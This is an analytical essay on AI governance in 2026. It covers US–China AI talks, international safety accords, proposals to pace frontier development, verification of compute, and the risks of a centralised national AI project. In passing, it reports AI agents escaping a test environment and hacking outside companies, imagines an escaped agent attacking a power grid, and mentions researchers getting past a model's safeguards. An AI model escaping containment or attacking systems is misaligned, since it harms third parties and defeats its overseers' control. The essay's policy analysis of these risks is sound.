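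Unlike companies, governments can sign treaties, send inspectors and pass laws that cover every developer in their country. Coordination between governments also requires fewer parties to agree. Ten companies form 45 pairs, any of which could have a dispute, compared with one pair for two governments.

But governments also have armies and keep secrets. A government that cheats on an agreement might gain a military advantage, rather than the customers a company might gain, so its rival has more reason to expect cheating. When coordination depends on a single pair of governments, a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs can also end cooperation on AI. State power therefore probably makes it easier to slow down companies within one country, but it is much less clear that it helps two countries slow down together.

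### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never said this before.

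When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "SI". Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as risks the two sides might need to discuss quickly. Arab48 notes that the White House document does not specify who will run the reporting channel or which incidents it covers.

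Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China in AI by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Published comparisons put the lead at about four to eight months. Before the summit, Trump had written that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi, by contrast, spoke of keeping AI under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

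An incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent that escaped from an American company attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick call might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. But a channel only works if both sides use it, and Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but have rarely used it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 to work on better crisis communication, but the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

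Bessent expected the United States and China to use their next summit, in Shenzhen, to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. China objected to the rule and threatened countermeasures.

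The two governments described the Shenzhen talks differently. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control. The American account came mainly from interviews and press conferences. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI and did not want AI alone to launch a major military operation. Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). On the day of the meeting, he had also rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

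The military understanding covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is less formal. The White House put the 2024 commitment in writing, and a Chinese summary echoed it. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find the new understanding in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even a detailed agreement of this kind would limit how armies use AI, but not how fast companies develop it.

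### Paris, the United Nations and the White House accord

Other countries have tried to reach wider agreements. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement therefore lacks the two countries that develop nearly all frontier models.

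Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), though he cannot impose one.

At home, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promises internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but its text leaves open the possibility that laws might later require the same steps (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

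| Step in 2026 | What the parties agreed to do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, September | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Any commitment to act on them |
| US–China incident channel, September | Set up a way to contact each other | Who runs it, and which incidents count |
| White House accord, September | Adopt controls, outside audits and board oversight | Legal penalties |
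| Paris Call, November | Test models and share alerts | Deadlines, common risk limits, the US and China |
| Shenzhen understanding, November | Keep humans involved in military decisions | A published text, definitions, monitoring |

None of these steps requires anyone to slow AI development or admit a foreign inspector, but the November chip rule has the force of law. So far the US government has been much more willing to restrict companies to hold China back than to accept limits alongside China.

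These steps do not yet give forecasters a reason to expect slower progress, but they could still lead to firmer commitments, because officials who already know each other and have compared testing methods could negotiate faster after a serious accident.

### The employees' letter

The strongest push for limits in 2026 came from within the AI industry. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said that the world might have to pace AI development while society prepared (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

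A week later, employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means limiting the speed of some AI development, usually automated AI research, when risks pass a set threshold. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools that a slowdown would need, but it does not call for an immediate slowdown.

Reports of the number of signatures differ because people kept signing:

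- SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 on the first day, 28 July. In a copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones.
- By the next day the total had passed 1,200, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
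- Willison (2026) gives 1,324 on 2 August, which fits the "over 1,300" in later accounts.

Nearly half of the first signatories worked at Anthropic. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) includes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn employee counts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff were among them, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which makes the letter hard to dismiss as a protest by junior staff.

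### Thresholds and a change of work

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to turn the letter into a policy. It finds decent evidence that companies are automating more of their research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that full automation could arrive by 2028, and in a simple METR forecast, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP is less sure that automation would greatly speed up progress or cause serious harm. It also calls the term "pacing" vague.

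In IFP's version, experts would first decide which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to other work, such as serving more customers, developing new applications, studying how to make automated research safer, or helping society defend itself against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

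Pacing need not slow AI progress below today's rate. If automation made research ten times faster and pacing cut that to three times, AI would still improve much faster than it does now. Unlike in a pause, the chips would stay in use and keep earning money, which should make the proposal easier for companies to accept.

Someone in government would have to set the thresholds and notice when a company crossed them. IFP wants to give the job to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. OpenAI alone planned to spend about 600 times that on compute in 2026. In the proposal, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, so they recommend preparations that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small.

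### A waiting period for new models

In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies and democratic governments agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that those governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block unsafe models. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

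The law would also require a company that trains a much stronger model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. People would study the new model during that time, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction under control.

The delay would depend on how much the new model speeds up research, because a company could keep using its older models in the meantime:

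extra time per model = wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup)

The speedup is how much faster researchers work with the new model than with the old one. If the speedup is 2 and the wait is 90 days, researchers using the old model get as much done during the wait as they would in 45 days with the new one, so the next model arrives 45 days late.

| Wait | Delay if the new model makes research 1.3 times faster | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
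|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 60 days | 14 days | 30 days | 54 days |
| 90 days | 21 days | 45 days | 81 days |

The rule would therefore slow progress only slightly while AI gives researchers modest help, and much more if each model greatly accelerated work on the next, which is roughly what a safeguard against runaway progress should do. The calculation assumes that the next model takes longer to build than the wait lasts and that nobody breaks the rule.

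Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research. It also postponed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused new frontier releases, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company can evidently slow down somewhat without a law. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so restraint by one company may affect which companies lead more than it slows progress at the frontier.

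### Objections to pacing

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself instead of the public. Anthropic can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up can, and a company that helps write the rules can favour practices it has already adopted.

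This criticism is stronger for audits and risk assessments, whose fixed costs weigh more on small companies, than for the waiting period. The waiting period would mostly affect whoever had just trained the strongest model, and Anthropic held or shared the record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index when Amodei proposed it. A leading company does not obviously gain from a rule that gives its competitors up to three months to catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run or have run competing AI companies, supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

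Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could stop it. In 2026 the Commerce Department shut off two Anthropic models over a flaw the company considered minor, and gave no public standard for the decision. A clear law with a right of appeal could reduce this danger, though a vague law would give officials more opportunities to intervene in the same way.

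Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Terry (2026) reports that the plan got a cool reception outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

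China is the hardest problem for any American law. Suppose that each American generation would normally take 153 days, the interval between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and that a waiting period adds 45 days:

progress lost each year = 365 × 45 ÷ (153 + 45) ≈ 83 days

If China kept up the original pace, a lead of six and a half months would disappear in a little over two years. With a delay of only 14 days per model, the lead would last more than six years. Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat too. So the United States could maintain a mild rule on its own for some time, but would eventually need an agreement with China or some other way to preserve its lead. Amodei therefore wants to keep strict chip controls while seeking that agreement.

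### What inspectors would have to check

Neither government is likely to accept limits if it cannot tell whether the other is cheating. Verification means using technical or legal methods to check that another party is keeping an agreement. For AI, inspectors would need to know how many chips a country has, where they are, and what it is using them for.

| What to check | What can help now | What remains difficult |
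|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records and export licences | Smuggled chips and secret domestic production |
| Data centres | Satellite images, cooling equipment and power supply | Small sites, and the purpose of the computing |
| Training runs | Company reports and evaluators with inside access | Proof that would satisfy a foreign rival without exposing secrets |
| Automated research | Evaluators with inside access | Telling research agents apart from agents working for customers |

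Satellites can already find large data centres, but estimates of their capacity are rough. Cottier and Bye's upper estimate for Huawei's site in Horinger was about four times their lower one. Inspecting only the largest sites would also miss most of the world's AI chips.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder still. Fist and colleagues describe several possible methods. Some AI chips can already report certain facts about the code they run in a way that is hard to fake. Inspectors could also repeat small parts of a calculation to check that a company had described it honestly, or use power meters to infer what kind of work a data centre was doing. Two countries might let an AI system they both trusted examine confidential records and report only whether either side had broken the rules.

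None of these methods is mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and the industry to form a consortium that would test the methods on real hardware and build one data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

Without better verification tools, governments might find a complete halt easier to check than a moderate limit. A data centre that has shut down uses little power or cooling, but one that has switched from dangerous research to customer service may look no different from outside. Fist and colleagues warn that "pacing" could therefore become a euphemism for "pausing". A waiting period like Amodei's would be especially hard to check from abroad, because inspectors would need to know which model was helping which researchers.

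Limits based on training compute are easier to define but become outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose two countries banned training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, after three years a legal run could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP when the ban began. The countries would have to lower the limit regularly or also restrict algorithmic research, which inspectors cannot monitor by satellite.

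IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to collect more information on Chinese AI companies, including from their executives and computer systems. This could deepen mistrust, but it might also make an agreement possible, since the United States would not have to take China's word for everything. The first major nuclear arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, relied on each side's own satellites and other monitoring instead of inspectors on the ground. Satellites would be less useful for monitoring AI, because they can spot large missile silos but cannot see inside a computer.

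### Would one national project be safer?

A government could avoid some of these problems at home by merging the leading companies into a single project. The main safety argument for a merger is that the project would have more time to investigate problems. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over China is seldom more than a year. A company that stopped for three months to investigate a problem might lose first place, but a merged project could stop for that long and probably still lead China.

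A law that made every American company wait would stop them from racing each other about as well as a merger would. The government would need authority over the companies, but it would not need to own them or run their research. A merger would mainly help if the government could not enforce such a law, perhaps because companies could hide what they were doing.

Security is a better argument for centralising. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND research which found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without government help. Having fewer targets would also reduce the risk. As an illustration, suppose that five companies have equally good models and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights to spies in a given year. If the thefts are independent:

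chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A theft would be less likely with a single project than with five companies, unless the single project's own risk was above 67%. But foreign spies would concentrate on that project, and if they succeeded, they could steal the combined work of all five companies.

The same concentration makes mistakes more dangerous. Five companies may try different ways of controlling their models, so a method that fails at one won't necessarily fail at the others. In a merged project, a bad decision could affect every frontier model in the country. Outsiders would also find fewer errors. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and the public learned in July that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test. If those models had been part of a classified project, outsiders might not have been able to test the safeguards or learn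 about the escape.

The strongest case against centralising AI development is that it could give a few people too much political power. Tyler Cowen's warning that a government with the most powerful AI could become "the bad guy itself" applies to democracies too. A government normally depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can resist an illegal order. If AI could do much of their work, the few people in charge of a state AI project might need far less of their cooperation. Private companies can also abuse power, but several competing companies check each other, and courts and regulators can check all of them. A government would find it harder to regulate a project that it ran and depended on for security.

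### Safety features for a project

Hastings-Woodhouse does not argue for or against a centralised project, but asks how to make one less dangerous if it happens. The paper, which draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, proposes seven features:

- Staff report dangerous abilities quickly, through protected channels if necessary.
- Both technical staff and leaders can order an emergency pause.
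- A board of technical experts has the legal power to stop a new training run.
- Internal auditors and a separate risk team check the people who manage the risks.
- A geopolitics division follows rivals' progress and plans for crises such as a theft or a threat of attack.
- A verification team develops ways to check a future international agreement.
- Written limits govern how much research the project's AI systems may do on their own.

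The reporting rules are the most detailed. Staff would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on a list, and whenever effective compute grew by a set factor. OpenAI's safety framework has used a factor of 2, Anthropic's 4 and Google DeepMind's 6. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, these correspond to:

log(2) ÷ log(12) ≈ 0.28 years, log(4) ÷ log(12) ≈ 0.56 years, log(6) ÷ log(12) ≈ 0.72 years

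If each doubling of effective compute triggered a report, one would be due about every three and a half months, which adds little to a quarterly schedule. The trigger would matter much more if AI began to accelerate research. Suppose raw compute still grew fourfold a year, but algorithms improved as much in one year as they would in ten years of threefold annual gains. Effective compute would then double about every three weeks, and reports would automatically become more frequent.

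For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for sending vital intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time for such messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

Fast warnings help only if someone is willing to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants Congress to give the board its authority. This is sensible because a rule that depends on one president may not survive the next. The Trump administration revoked Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to report very large training runs after about fifteen months. Even a board with legal authority would be under great pressure if the president said that China was about to win.

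The Manhattan Project shows how hard it can be to stop a project after its original purpose is gone. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its own bomb effort, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first bomb test still went ahead in July. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, and governments could just as easily find new reasons to continue a national AI project.
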